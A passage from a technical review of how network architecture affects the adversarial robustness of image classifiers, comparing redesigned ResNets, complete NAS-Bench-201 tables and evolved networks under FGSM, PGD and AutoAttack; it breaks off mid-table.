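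Training recipes differ enough between papers to change the score of even an unmodified ResNet-50. It scored 34.96% here, while the ReLU version that Bai and colleagues trained scored 26.41% under the same attack and limit. This 8.6-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from the whole redesign.

On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues applied their rules to WRN-28-10 and trained both versions with four recipes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

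| Recipe | Standard design (%) | New design (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.45 | 51.96 | 3.5 |
| TRADES | 51.79 | 52.10 | 0.3 |
| MART | 50.30 | 50.81 | 0.5 |
| With 1 million generated images | 61.66 | 65.11 | 3.5 |

TRADES improves the standard design by 3.3 points but the new one by only 0.1. TRADES and the new design apparently solve largely the same problem here, so the measured gain from each depends on which is added first. The gain from design therefore can't simply be added to the gain from training.

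The same applies to individual parts. On ImageNet, SiLU raised robust accuracy by several points. On CIFAR-10, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reports that smooth activation functions mostly failed to beat ReLU with the basic recipe but beat it with the advanced one, and that their success depended on the weight decay. The two papers also initially reported conflicting results for standard squeeze-and-excitation. Peng and colleagues traced the conflict to a setting that controls the size of its internal layers. Larger internal layers improved robustness, while very small ones made the network worse than one without squeeze-and-excitation.

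### Are proportions size or architecture?

The advantage of a network with the 7:3 ratio supports neither the capacity claim nor the topology claim. The network has fewer parameters than a WideResNet with the same FLOPs, and it uses the same operations and connections. The two differ in their ratio of width to depth, which is part of architecture in the ordinary sense, but counting it separately from both size and topology is clearest.

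At 40 billion FLOPs, WRN-70-16 with the new block and its old proportions scored 57.78% under CW-40, while RobustResNet-A4, which has both the new block and the new proportions, scored 57.9%. The new block alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the 3.4-point gain, and the new proportions mainly reduce the parameter count, from 270 million to 147 million. Yet the same researchers report that the new proportions alone improve ordinary WideResNets by about two points, so the two gains overlap almost completely at this size.

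The robustness gain from bottleneck blocks and hierarchical convolutions may come partly from added depth. A bottleneck block has three layers instead of two, and a hierarchical convolution adds a further chain of convolutions inside the block. If the extra depth helps, some of the gain credited to topology comes from a better ratio of depth to width. An experiment could test this by comparing the blocks at equal FLOPs and an equal number of sequential layers, adjusting width to fit.

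The researchers' own data give some evidence that greater depth helps. They trained networks with 343 combinations of stage depths and 512 combinations of stage widths, and the rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.56 for total depth and 0.22 for total width. They call neither correlation substantial, but 0.56 is moderate. Because they didn't hold FLOPs fixed in this experiment, the correlation with depth may partly reflect extra computation.

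The best proportions may also depend on the dataset, the budget and the attack. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* argues that fixed ratios are suboptimal and trains a controller to shrink each stage of a large WideResNet to suit these conditions. Against AutoAttack, the controller shrank the last stage most, in line with the hand-made rules. But it learned from robust accuracy measured on only 256 images per task, which has a standard error of about three percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. Tailoring a network to a particular attack is also of limited use when the defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

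### What equal FLOPs leave unequal

Networks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in parameters. RobustResNets have 41 to 47% fewer parameters than the WideResNets they beat, so their advantage doesn't come from having more. Having fewer may help, though, because a smaller network can overfit less on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. If so, the advantage of a better design should shrink with more data. It does for WRN-70-16, where Peng and colleagues' rules gained 1.9 points with CIFAR-10 alone, 1.3 with a million generated images and 0.4 with 50 million. But for WRN-28-10, the gain was 3.5 points both with and without a million generated images, so reduced overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

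Using the same training recipe for every network doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Wide networks need a stronger TRADES penalty than narrow ones, so using one penalty for all could favour the narrow, deep RobustResNets over WRN-70-16. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, using the best penalty instead of the common one raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.2 points for WRN-34-10 and by 1.1 for a network half as wide. Tuning the penalty for each network might shrink the RobustResNets' lead, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

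A deep, narrow network may also take longer to classify an image than a shallow, wide one with the same FLOPs, because a processor has to compute layers one after another but can compute the channels within a layer in parallel. The 7:3 ratio could therefore be a poor choice for someone with a limit on response time, even though it is the most robust at a given FLOP count.

The new designs also received far more tuning on CIFAR-10 than the WideResNets they were compared with, which exaggerates their advantage on that dataset. CIFAR-100 provides a useful check, and the RobustResNets' gains there, 1.5 to 2.9 points, are smaller than their gains on CIFAR-10 at every budget.

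## Complete tables of small search spaces

An architecture search tests only some of the possible designs and reports the best one it finds. You can't tell from its result how good the untested designs are, or whether the winner beats a typical design of the same size. If the winners have something in common, the search method may be the reason, since supernets tend to favour large candidates. Training and testing every design in a search space avoids these problems. It shows how each design ranks and how widely the scores vary, and it lets anyone compare designs of equal size.

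A complete table still contains noise, so its top score is probably a little too high. Averages over many designs are more reliable because the errors in individual scores mostly cancel out.

Two groups have tested every design in NAS-Bench-201. This search space is much smaller than the one from which Guo and colleagues chose their RobNets, which has 270 million cells, too many for anyone to train them all.

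### The 6,466 cells of NAS-Bench-201

Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang published NAS-Bench-201 in 2020 as a common test bed for search methods. Each network repeats one cell 15 times, in three stages of five cells with 16, 32 and 64 channels. A cell has four nodes, each holding a set of features. Node 1 is the cell's input and node 4 is its output. An edge runs from each node to every later one, making six in total, and each node adds up what arrives on its incoming edges.

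Each edge has one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling (which blurs the features by averaging neighbouring values), a skip connection, or "zeroize", which removes the edge. Five choices for each of six edges give $5^6=15{,}625$ cells. Many of these compute the same function, so only 6,466 are distinct.

Size is unusually easy to control in this space. Practically all of a cell's weights are in its convolutions, and all the features inside a cell have the same resolution and number of channels. A cell with $n_3$ 3×3 convolutions and $n_1$ 1×1 convolutions therefore has

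$$(9n_3+n_1)\,C^2 \text{ weights}\qquad\text{and}\qquad (9n_3+n_1)\,C^2HW \text{ multiply-adds},$$

where $C$ is the number of channels and $H\times W$ the resolution. Parameters and FLOPs therefore put the cells in the same order, which they often fail to do for other networks. And since $n_1$ is at most six, two cells can have the same number of weights only if they contain the same number of each kind of convolution. There are 28 possible combinations, so the whole space divides into 28 groups of equal size.

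All of these networks are small. The largest cell has a 3×3 convolution on every edge, which gives the network about 1.5 million weights in its cells and 212 million multiply-adds per CIFAR-10 image. WideResNet-28-10 is about 25 times as large by either measure. Almost a quarter of the 15,625 possible cells contain at most one convolution. Scores across the whole space are bound to vary widely, partly because it includes many networks that nobody would choose to build.

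### Every cell attacked after standard training

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked networks that had already had standard training, one for each of the 6,466 cells. Larger cells were generally more robust, as the capacity claim predicts. But among 408 cells with the same parameter count, mean accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%. Jung and colleagues concluded that choosing the topology carefully can substantially affect robustness.

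These 408 cells are more closely matched in size than the networks in most comparisons, because they have equal parameter counts and practically equal FLOPs. Total size therefore can't explain the 19-point range among them. Their wiring can differ in several ways. Two convolutions can run in sequence, which makes the cell deeper, or in parallel. Zeroize can also cut a convolution off from the output, so that its weights count toward the total but do nothing. Some of the lowest scores may come from such cells, in which case part of the range reflects a difference in the number of working weights.

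The main weakness is the mean, which combines results for FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack at limits from 0.1/255 to 8/255. A change of 0.1/255 is a tenth of one colour level, so saving the picture in an ordinary image file would round it away. When Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) averaged the results for only FGSM and PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, the best of all 6,466 standard-trained designs reached about 30%. A cell that averages 40% over the full set must therefore get much of its score from smaller perturbations or from Square Attack. The 19-point range is evidence that topology affects how well an undefended network tolerates tiny changes, but it is weak evidence about resistance to attacks at the usual limit of 8/255.

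*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) used the accuracies measured by Jung and colleagues to test 15 zero-cost proxies, which are scores that predict robustness without training each network. Scores based on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, were among the best predictors. A group of "baseline" proxies did about as well. In this literature, that label usually covers simple quantities such as parameter count and FLOPs. If it does here, the result fits Jung and colleagues' finding that larger cells are generally more robust. The predictions were most accurate for FGSM, the weakest of the gradient attacks.

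### Every cell adversarially trained

Wu, Liu and colleagues, who also proved the kernel theorem for adversarial training, then trained all 6,466 designs adversarially and published the results as NAS-RobBench-201. They used seven-step PGD with a limit of 8/255 and trained every network for 50 passes through the data. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which contains ImageNet photographs from 120 classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. Training each network from three random starting points on each dataset took about 58,000 runs and 107,000 GPU-hours. A run took less than two hours on average, which is only possible because the networks are so small.

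On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues describe accuracies from about 40% to 70% under FGSM, and they conclude that the choice of architecture is immensely important. The 70% figure matches the best design's score at the mild limit of 3/255, and some designs score well below 40%. Under PGD-20 at 8/255, the best design reaches 48.2%.

Many more designs score close to the best than this spread suggests. Wu and colleagues used the table to check several search methods, since they could look up the robustness of any design a method chose. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Random search picks 150 designs at random and keeps the best. Local search also tests 150, but repeatedly moves from one design to a better one that differs in one operation. Both methods' scores are averages over 100 searches.

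| Method | Clean | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the space | 79.4 | 69.2 | 48.2 |
| Local search for PGD accuracy | 79.4 | 68.9 | 48.1 |
| Local search for clean accuracy | 79.6 | 69.2 | 47.8 |
| Random search for PGD accuracy | 77.1 | 67.1 | 47.1 |
| Random search for clean accuracy | 77.9 | 67.6 | 47.0 |
| KNAS, a score without training | 76.7 | 67.0 | 47.2 |
| NASI, a score without training | 66.6 | 56.7 | 37.9 |
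| AdvRush | 58.7 | 48.9 | 33.0 |
| DARTS | 33.2 | 28.5 | 21.3 |

Random search comes within 1.1 points of the best possible PGD accuracy at 8/255. The best of 150 random picks from 6,466 designs ranks about 43rd on average, so roughly 40 designs lie within about a point of the top, and the choice among them hardly matters. Each score has a sampling error of about half a point, so nobody can say with confidence which of these designs is the most robust.

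Searching for robustness also gained very little over searching for clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues say that methods find more robust designs when they search by FGSM or PGD accuracy, but at 8/255 using PGD accuracy gained only 0.1 to 0.3 points. At 3/255 it gained nothing, and both random and local search did slightly better using only clean accuracy.

AdvRush scored 14 points below random search here, although its network had held up well in comparisons within its own, larger search space. This is a problem for claims about robust search methods in general, because a method can do well in the space its inventors developed it for and fail in another. Without a complete table, it's hard to notice how much better the alternatives were.

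### What the best cells have in common

The ten most robust cells on CIFAR-10 look much alike. The favoured operation is a 3×3 convolution on five of the six edges and a skip connection on the remaining one, the fourth. Wu and colleagues read this as advice about which operations to choose, but a 3×3 convolution also has the most weights and does the most arithmetic of the available operations. It has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution and does nine times as much arithmetic, while the other three operations have no weights. A cell with five 3×3 convolutions has $45C^2$ weights, compared with an average of $12C^2$ over all 15,625 cells. The capacity claim alone would predict most of this pattern.

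The top designs tend to have a skip connection on the fourth edge, which in the usual numbering runs straight from the cell's input to its output. This shortcut turns the cell into a kind of residual block, but it takes the place of a convolution that holds a sixth of the largest cell's weights. If size were all that mattered, the best cell would have 3×3 convolutions on all six edges. The skip connection is therefore modest evidence for the topology claim, though it may help mainly by making the network easier to train.

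Wu and colleagues also looked at how many edges a cell can lose. They grouped the designs by number of zeroized edges and took the most robust one from each group. All figures are percentages.

| Edges removed | Clean | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5 | 69.2 | 48.3 |
| 1 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 67.8 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 74.6 | 64.7 | 44.4 |
| 4 | 53.2 | 45.3 | 31.9 |

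Removing two edges lowers robust accuracy at 8/255 by only 1.2 points, even though it leaves room for at most four convolutions. Removing the fourth edge then lowers it by another 12.5 points. So the density that Guo and colleagues associated with robustness adds little here beyond the first few edges.

That sudden drop may come mainly from losing any route around the convolutions, rather than from lost capacity. A cell with only two edges can have only one route from its input to its output, so nothing can bypass a convolution. A cell with three edges can hold two convolutions in a row and a skip connection around them, with exactly the same number of weights as a two-edge cell with the same convolutions. This explanation is a guess, because Wu and colleagues don't list which cells won each group, but their published data would settle it.

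Wu and colleagues also checked these five designs for gradient masking. PGD was always at least as strong as FGSM, and every network's accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation limit was large enough. The sparsest design showed one sign of masking. At 3/255, Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 44.3% and PGD to 45.3%, although an attack that uses no gradients shouldn't beat one that does. The gap is small, and they judged that none of the designs had gradient masking.

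### Which rankings agree

Both groups tested the same cells, so their results can be compared to see whether a design that does well by one measure also does well by another. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the designs under two measures, ignoring the size of the gaps between them. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the rank correlation of several measures with PGD accuracy after adversarial training. All attacks have a limit of 8/255.

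| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy after adversarial training | 0.998 |
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after standard training | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy after standard training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after standard training | 0.382 |

The correlation of 0.985 means that, after adversarial training, the designs that classify clean images well are nearly always the robust ones too. Cubuk and colleagues had found a similar link in their search, and it suggests that architecture mostly affects robustness here by making the network a better or worse classifier in general. Wu and colleagues' tests with ordinary image damage point the same way. They ran all the designs on pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and digital noise. For 14 of them, accuracy at the highest severity had a rank correlation of more than 0.9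 with robust accuracy. (Low contrast was the exception, with a correlation of about −0.55, so the more robust designs tended to cope worse with it.)

But 0.985 leaves more disagreement than it seems to. For $n$ designs without ties, a rank correlation of $\rho$ implies a typical (root-mean-square) difference in rank of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)(n^2-1)}{6}} .$$

With $n=6{,}466$ and $\rho=0.985$, that is about 320 places. The correlation is high largely because good designs are easy to separate from very poor ones. Wu and colleagues note that the two rankings agree well among the poor designs but less well among the good ones, which are the only ones anyone would use. These disagreements matter little, though, because the good designs have such similar scores.

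At 0.382, a design's place in the two rankings typically differs by about 2,100, not much better than the roughly 2,600 for unrelated rankings. Wu and colleagues conclude that a design that looks robust after standard training may not be robust after adversarial training. The ten best designs in one table also use noticeably different operations from the ten best in the other.

Part of the reason is probably that standard-trained networks have almost no robustness at 8/255. If most designs score close to zero under PGD, tiny differences decide their order and the ranking is mostly noise. The FGSM result supports this. FGSM is weak enough to leave many standard-trained networks with some accuracy, and their FGSM ranking has a correlation of 0.937 with PGD accuracy after adversarial training, but only 0.487 with their PGD ranking before it. The low figure of 0.382 may only mean that PGD at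 8/255 is too strong to rank undefended networks, so it doesn't show that topology has completely different effects under the two kinds of training.

Clean accuracy after standard training predicted robustness after adversarial training better than the undefended networks' accuracy under either attack did. Someone picking a cell from this space for adversarial training could do quite well by training the candidates normally, choosing by clean accuracy, and leaving attacks until the end.

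Valentim and colleagues object to relying on adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training makes it hard to tell what the architecture contributes. The objection is fair if the question is whether some designs are robust without any defence. But the adversarially trained table is the relevant one for someone who intends to use adversarial training.

### The missing comparison at equal size

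Wu and colleagues don't compare their adversarially trained networks at fixed parameters or FLOPs, and apparently no published analysis of their data does either, though the data are well suited to it. One could sort the cells into the 28 groups whose members have the same number of each type of convolution, then compare the spread in robustness within groups to the spread between them. Topology would matter a great deal if cells in the same group differed almost as much as cells in the whole space, while size would explain most of the differences if the groups hardly overlapped.

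Anyone doing this should first remove the idle convolutions, or count only those that affect the output. It would also help to record the longest chain of convolutions in each cell, which can be up to three. Cells of equal size can differ in depth because the same number of convolutions can form a long chain or a short one. Unless depth is recorded, an apparent effect of wiring could be an effect of depth, as it could be for the improved residual blocks that other researchers compared at equal FLOPs.

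Every network in the space also has the same number of channels, whatever its cell, so the table favours cells with many convolutions, as Ning and colleagues' supernets did. Even when sorted, the table can't show which cell would be best if each cell's width were set to fit a fixed compute budget.

### From small cells to large networks

Wu and colleagues found that designs in this space that did well on CIFAR-10 also tended to do well on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, and they suggest searching on a small dataset to find designs for a larger one. But the pictures in all three datasets are tiny, and the networks have the same overall layout and width. The finding therefore supports moving a cell from one set of tiny pictures to another, but not to full-size photographs or to a network thirty times larger.

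In Ning and colleagues' experiments, the rankings of architectures changed with both the compute budget and the dataset, which is a reason to doubt that rankings from small search spaces hold more generally. *On Adversarial Robustness* reports that, without adversarial training, searched networks were more robust than hand-designed ones on small datasets and simple tasks but less robust on larger and harder ones.

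Results from these small networks probably also overstate how much size matters in large ones. Widening WideResNets trained with TRADES produced nearly all its gain below 12 million parameters. Every network in NAS-Bench-201 is far smaller than that, so each extra convolution is likely to help a lot. Training matters too. The thinnest of those WideResNets, with half a million parameters and the usual TRADES penalty, scored 47.8% under PGD-20, practically the same as the best of all 6,466 cells, which probably has more than twice as many weights. The training recipes differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two designs, but it suggests that choosing a better recipe may help more than choosing the best cell from a complete table.

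The space also leaves out many choices that mattered in larger networks. It has no attention, no choice of stem or activation function, and no way to change the proportions of depth and width between stages. Wu and colleagues list the absence of vision transformers and the small number of designs as limitations. Valentim and colleagues similarly object that Jung and colleagues' table is useful only to methods that search the same cells with the same operations. Still, *HERCULES* (2026) describes the table of adversarially trained networks as a common evaluation framework for future work on robust architecture search.

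NARes, a table of adversarially trained WideResNet variants, covers networks closer to those people use for robust classification. WideResNets differ mainly in depth and width, so researchers can use the table to test rules about proportions that were worked out by hand, such as making the last stage small. It can't replace the NAS-Bench-201 tables, because the wiring inside a WideResNet block stays much the same. Testing the topology claim at realistic sizes would require varying the wiring and the width together, which would mean training far more than 6,466 networks.

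## Networks tested without adversarial training

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as standard training and usually lowers clean accuracy. An architecture that resisted attacks without it would avoid both drawbacks. Several groups have searched for one, and some say they found it, but their definitions of "inherently robust" vary.

An architecture may be more robust than others in three senses. It may be *slower to fail*, keeping more accuracy than other networks under weak attacks or tiny changes after standard training, though a strong attack at the usual perturbation limit still brings its accuracy close to zero. It may be *easier to train robustly*, ending up more robust than other networks of its size after the same adversarial training. Or it may be *robust outright*, keeping much of its accuracy under a strong attack at the usual limit after training on clean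 images alone. Architectures with a built-in Lipschitz bound are robust outright to some extent, but their clean accuracy is much lower. The bolder claim is that networks of ordinary layers can also be robust outright if an architecture search arranges the layers well enough.

An FGSM score can only show that a network fails more slowly than another. On CIFAR-10, a useful baseline for outright robustness is 10% accuracy, because a network that gives every image the same label scores 10% under any attack.

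### Evolving a network against stored examples

Vargas and Kotyan (2019), in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, claimed to have found an inherently robust network. They reasoned that if a search space contains a robust architecture, a search that rewards resistance to attack should find it. They suspected that earlier searches had used too small a space, so they built a much larger one. Image networks usually put their convolutions first and their fully connected layers last. In their space, either type could feed the other, and the search could combine the outputs of several layers by joining, adding or multiplying them.

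Their search, RAS, kept separate populations of layers, blocks made from those layers, and networks made from those blocks. It started with 25 random networks and mutated each one five times per generation, for instance by changing a filter size, adding a connection or swapping a block. Networks competed only against others with a similar structure, which kept unusual designs from being eliminated early. To save time, the search trained candidates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in most generations and on all 50,000 in every tenth generation.

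A network's fitness was its clean accuracy plus its accuracy on 2,812 stored adversarial images. Vargas and Kotyan had made these by attacking other models: a ResNet, a capsule network, an adversarially trained network and one protected by feature squeezing. They found the perturbations by evolutionary search, without gradients. The attacks changed up to ten pixels by any amount in 1,648 images and every pixel slightly in the other 1,164.

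For comparison, Vargas and Kotyan also ran two existing searches, DeepArchitect and SMASH, using the same combined score. The table shows the error rates of the networks that the three searches found.

| Search | Error on clean test images | Error on stored adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepArchitect | 25% | 75% |
| SMASH | 23% | 82% |
| RAS | 18% | 42% |

When DeepArchitect and SMASH searched for clean accuracy alone, their networks had error rates of 11% and 4%. Adding the stored images to the score made the networks they found much less accurate, and those networks were still easy to fool. Vargas and Kotyan concluded that the RAS network was inherently robust and that its robustness rivalled that achieved by adversarial training.

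The researchers looked for the reason in the network's structure. In four places, a fully connected layer between convolutions expands the features into a higher-dimensional space, and parallel paths with different numbers of filters follow. They suggest that the expansion makes the classes easier to separate. But they inspected only one winning network, and they did not remove the unusual parts and retrain it to see whether those parts matter.

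### Why stored examples are a weaker test

Let $z_i$ be a stored adversarial version of image $x_i$, made within a limit $\epsilon_i$, and let $\hat y(z)$ be the label that the network gives to $z$. Accuracy on the stored images and true robust accuracy are related by

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[\hat y(z_i)=y_i\big]\;\;\ge\;\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\min_{\|z-x_i\|\le\epsilon_i}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(z)=y_i\big].$$

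The left side is the network's accuracy on the stored images, each of which shows one permitted change. The right side counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every permitted change. The left side can therefore never be smaller, but it can be much larger. A network could classify all 2,812 stored images correctly and still have a robust accuracy of zero if, for each one, another change of the same size caused a misclassification.

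Stored adversarial examples are informative when the new network shares the weaknesses of the models they were made against. Su and colleagues had found that most adversarial ImageNet examples fooled only networks from the same family as their target. The RAS network looks very different from a ResNet, and it may withstand examples made for a ResNet for that reason alone. Worse, a search that rewards resistance to those examples will favour networks unlike the original targets, whether or not they are robust.

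Vargas and Kotyan used stored images because attacking every candidate would have been too slow. That justifies using them during the search, but not in the final test, which involves a single network. They report no direct attack on that network, and they scored it on the same 2,812 images that had guided the search. *On Adversarial Robustness* criticises both the fixed images and the lack of attacks that use the network's own gradients. The network's 33-point lead over DeepArchitect is too large to attribute to chance, but without a direct attack it doesn't show that the network is robust outright.

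Even the 42% is hard to interpret. The network also misclassifies 18% of clean test images, so it may have misclassified some of the stored images even before they were altered. The figure is also hard to compare with results from adversarial training, which usually prepares networks for small changes to every pixel, whereas most of the stored images have a few pixels changed by any amount.

### A pair of networks of equal size

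In *RoCo-NAS*, Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues also searched with stored adversarial examples, using 9,791 made against four well-known networks. They looked for networks with high clean accuracy, high accuracy on the stored examples and few FLOPs. The best RoCo-NAS network scored 82.15% on the stored examples, compared with 75.77% for the best network from a baseline search that ignored robustness. However, the RoCo-NAS networks had up to eight times as many parameters as the baseline networks.

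To separate robustness from size, they picked one network from each search with nearly the same size and attacked both directly.

| Search | Parameters | FLOPs | PGD (%) | C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.27M | 34.2M | 50.96 | 26.55 |
| RoCo-NAS | 3.13M | 32.2M | 56.56 | 33.78 |

C&W is another gradient-based attack. Geraeinejad and colleagues concluded that their search finds networks that are inherently robust "regardless of the model complexity". One matched pair can show that something other than size matters, but it can't rule out an effect of size, and their own graphs show robustness rising with FLOPs.

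The RoCo-NAS paper describes its PGD attack as a "weak variation" and gives its limit as 1, with no unit. This probably means one colour level, an eighth of the usual limit, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a limit of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. If so, the paper shows that the RoCo-NAS network fails more slowly than a baseline network of the same size, which is a more modest finding than inherent robustness.

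### Searched and hand-designed networks under direct attack

*On Adversarial Robustness* reports direct attacks on many existing designs that had received only standard training. The researchers compared five hand-designed networks (two ResNets, two DenseNets and a VGG) with networks found by searching for high clean accuracy. They limited the attacks to an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255 and used four datasets, including Flowers-102, which has about 8,000 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each group, in per cent. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the network's top five guesses.

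| Data | Attack | Hand-designed | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 50.1–53.5 | 51.7–66.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 20.0–26.2 | 3.2–11.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 17.1–22.9 | 24.9–34.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-10 | 4.3–7.4 | 2.3–3.1 |
| Flowers-102 | FGSM | 54.0–72.2 | 40.1–64.5 |
| Flowers-102 | PGD-10 | 11.2–27.6 | 2.7–19.3 |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 32.8–61.9 | 47.9–59.6 |
| ImageNet | PGD-10 | 1.6–10.5 | 2.9–6.5 |

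The researchers concluded that searched networks are more robust on small datasets and under weak attacks, while hand-designed ones are more robust on larger or harder tasks and under stronger attacks. The effect of attack strength is clear on both CIFAR datasets, where searched networks generally did better under FGSM but all did worse than every hand-designed network under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have produced the wrong ranking of the two groups.

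The claim about larger tasks is less well supported, because the two groups overlap on ImageNet and Flowers-102. The best network on ImageNet was a hand-designed DenseNet, but the searched networks averaged 55% under FGSM, compared with 46% for the hand-designed ones. On Flowers-102, DARTS beat four of the five hand-designed networks under PGD. The ImageNet comparison also excludes the EfficientNets, which are enlarged versions of a searched network. One of them scored 17.0% under PGD, well above the best hand-designed network.

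The ImageNet results are also odd. ResNet-18 scored 21.65% under AutoPGD (which Croce and Hein call APGD) but only 2.41% under plain PGD, even though AutoPGD should be the stronger attack. This is likely because AutoPGD keeps an image as soon as the network's first guess is wrong, when the true label is often still among the top five guesses.

Larger ResNets and DenseNets were more robust on ImageNet. The EfficientNets' robustness improved overall up to 19 million parameters, then fell from 17.0% to 9.4% at the next size, 30 million. The researchers took this as a limit on what parameters alone can do, but unsuitable input size may explain the drop. They gave every EfficientNet images of 224×224 pixels, although the larger versions are designed for larger images, and clean accuracy fell at the same point.

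They also tested why searched networks did badly under PGD by building networks from random cells in the DARTS search space and training them the usual way. These averaged 14.5% under PGD over four attempts, while DARTS scored 7.1%. The random networks varied a lot (±4.7 points), but the difference suggests that searching for clean accuracy had picked unusually fragile cells from that space. Combining several small random networks into one, with the same total number of cells, raised the score to 21.7%.

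### Evolved networks that fall to zero

An undefended ResNet-18 that keeps 24% of its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 would be remarkable, and other researchers have not found such a result. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) attacked networks from two evolutionary searches, DENSER and NSGA-Net. Both searches optimized clean accuracy, and NSGA-Net also minimized FLOPs. They used the original developers' published weights and added a WideResNet for comparison. All the networks had standard training on CIFAR-10. Perturbations were limited to 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Accuracies are percentages of the whole test set.

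| Network | Parameters | FGSM | FGSM, ten random starts | 50 steps, $L_\infty$ | 50 steps, ten starts, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5M | 28.9 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DENSER | 10.8M | 16.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| NSGA-Net, whole-network search | 3.4M | 35.1 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NSGA-Net, largest cell-based version | 4.1M | 55.1 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With enough steps, the $L_\infty$ attack fooled every network on every image. Even repeating FGSM from ten random starting points removed at least half of the accuracy the networks had kept under plain FGSM, so much of their apparent resistance came from the attacker having only one try.

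DENSER is the exception under $L_2$. Its 18.1% accuracy is higher than a constant label would score, which makes it the best case for outright robustness among these networks. But the $L_2$ limit is fairly small. Shifting every value by 8/255 makes a change 3.5 times as long as that limit allows, which helps explain how the same network can score zero under $L_\infty$. DENSER's $L_2$ accuracy was also still falling as the attack got stronger, from 30.8% after 10 steps to 24.1% after 50 and 21.8% after 100. Valentim and colleagues didn't use a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking could account for some of the remaining accuracy.

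They also found that mistakenly applying the attacker's limit at the wrong step can make fragile networks look robust. Many networks normalise an image before processing it, by subtracting an average and dividing by the typical spread of the pixel values. For the NSGA-Nets, this enlarges every perturbation about fourfold. The attacker's limit should apply to the original image. If someone applies it after normalisation, the attacker can make only about a quarter of the intended change. For the smallest cell-based NSGA-Net, this mistake raises accuracy under the strongest $L_2$ attack from 0.1% to 40.1%, with the same weights.

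*On Adversarial Robustness* may also have applied its limit after normalisation. It reports that NSGA-Net scored 66.1% under FGSM and 11.1% under ten-step PGD. For their largest NSGA-Net, Valentim and colleagues measured 55.1% and 0.02% with the limit on the original image, and 63.6% and 12.7% with the limit after normalisation, which is much closer. This explanation is only a guess, and the two groups may have used different versions of the network. If it is right, the CIFAR rankings in *On Adversarial Robustness* may still hold, but for a limit nearer 2/255.

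### How NERO-Net was evolved

With NERO-Net, Valentim and colleagues tried to evolve robust networks. They gave each candidate standard training on CIFAR-10 and then attacked it directly with FGSM at 8/255, because they consider stored examples an inadequate substitute. They left out adversarial training, hoping to measure what the architecture itself contributes.

Each of five runs started from the whole-network version of NSGA-Net, which has 3.4 million parameters, and created candidates by mutating copies of it. Mutations could add, copy or remove layers, change the number of filters, or connect a layer to any of the five layers before it. Each run tested 400 candidates and trained each for at most 30 minutes.

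Fitness combined clean accuracy $C$ with accuracy under attack $A$:

$$F_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C\,A}{C+\beta^2A},\qquad C=\frac{N_c}{N},\qquad A=\frac{N_a}{N_c}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $N_c$ the number that the network classifies correctly before the attack, and $N_a$ the number of those that it still classifies correctly afterwards. Valentim and colleagues set $\beta=4$, which gives clean accuracy much more weight than accuracy under FGSM. For the winning network, ten more points of clean accuracy would have raised the fitness nearly three times as much as ten more points of accuracy under FGSM.

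Because $A$ is calculated by dividing by $N_c$, a network that labels every image "cat" scores 100%. It is right about all the cats, and no attack can change its answer. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalised any network that gave more than 90% of the images the same label. They also scored candidates on clean accuracy alone until the population averaged 80%.

They acknowledge that FGSM can overestimate robustness, but argue that a stronger attack would have reduced nearly every undefended candidate to about zero, leaving the search no way to choose between them. That is a real difficulty, but a many-step attack with a much smaller perturbation limit would also leave differences between candidates. It would measure more directly which ones are slower to fail, though it would take more computation. Selecting for FGSM accuracy may also favour networks whose loss surface is so sharply curved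 that the single step fails to find an adversarial example. AdvRush was designed to penalise this curvature.

### NERO-Net after standard training

The search improved the accuracy it was measuring, under FGSM, by more than 18 points between the early and late generations. The best network scored 87.49% on clean images and 33.25% under FGSM. Valentim and colleagues then trained this design for 350 epochs, ten times from different random starts, and did the same with NSGA-Net. The table gives each network's accuracy under attack, first on the images it classified correctly before the attack and then on the whole test set. The whole-set figures are $C\times A$, rounded.

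| Attack | NSGA-Net (%) | NERO-Net (%) |
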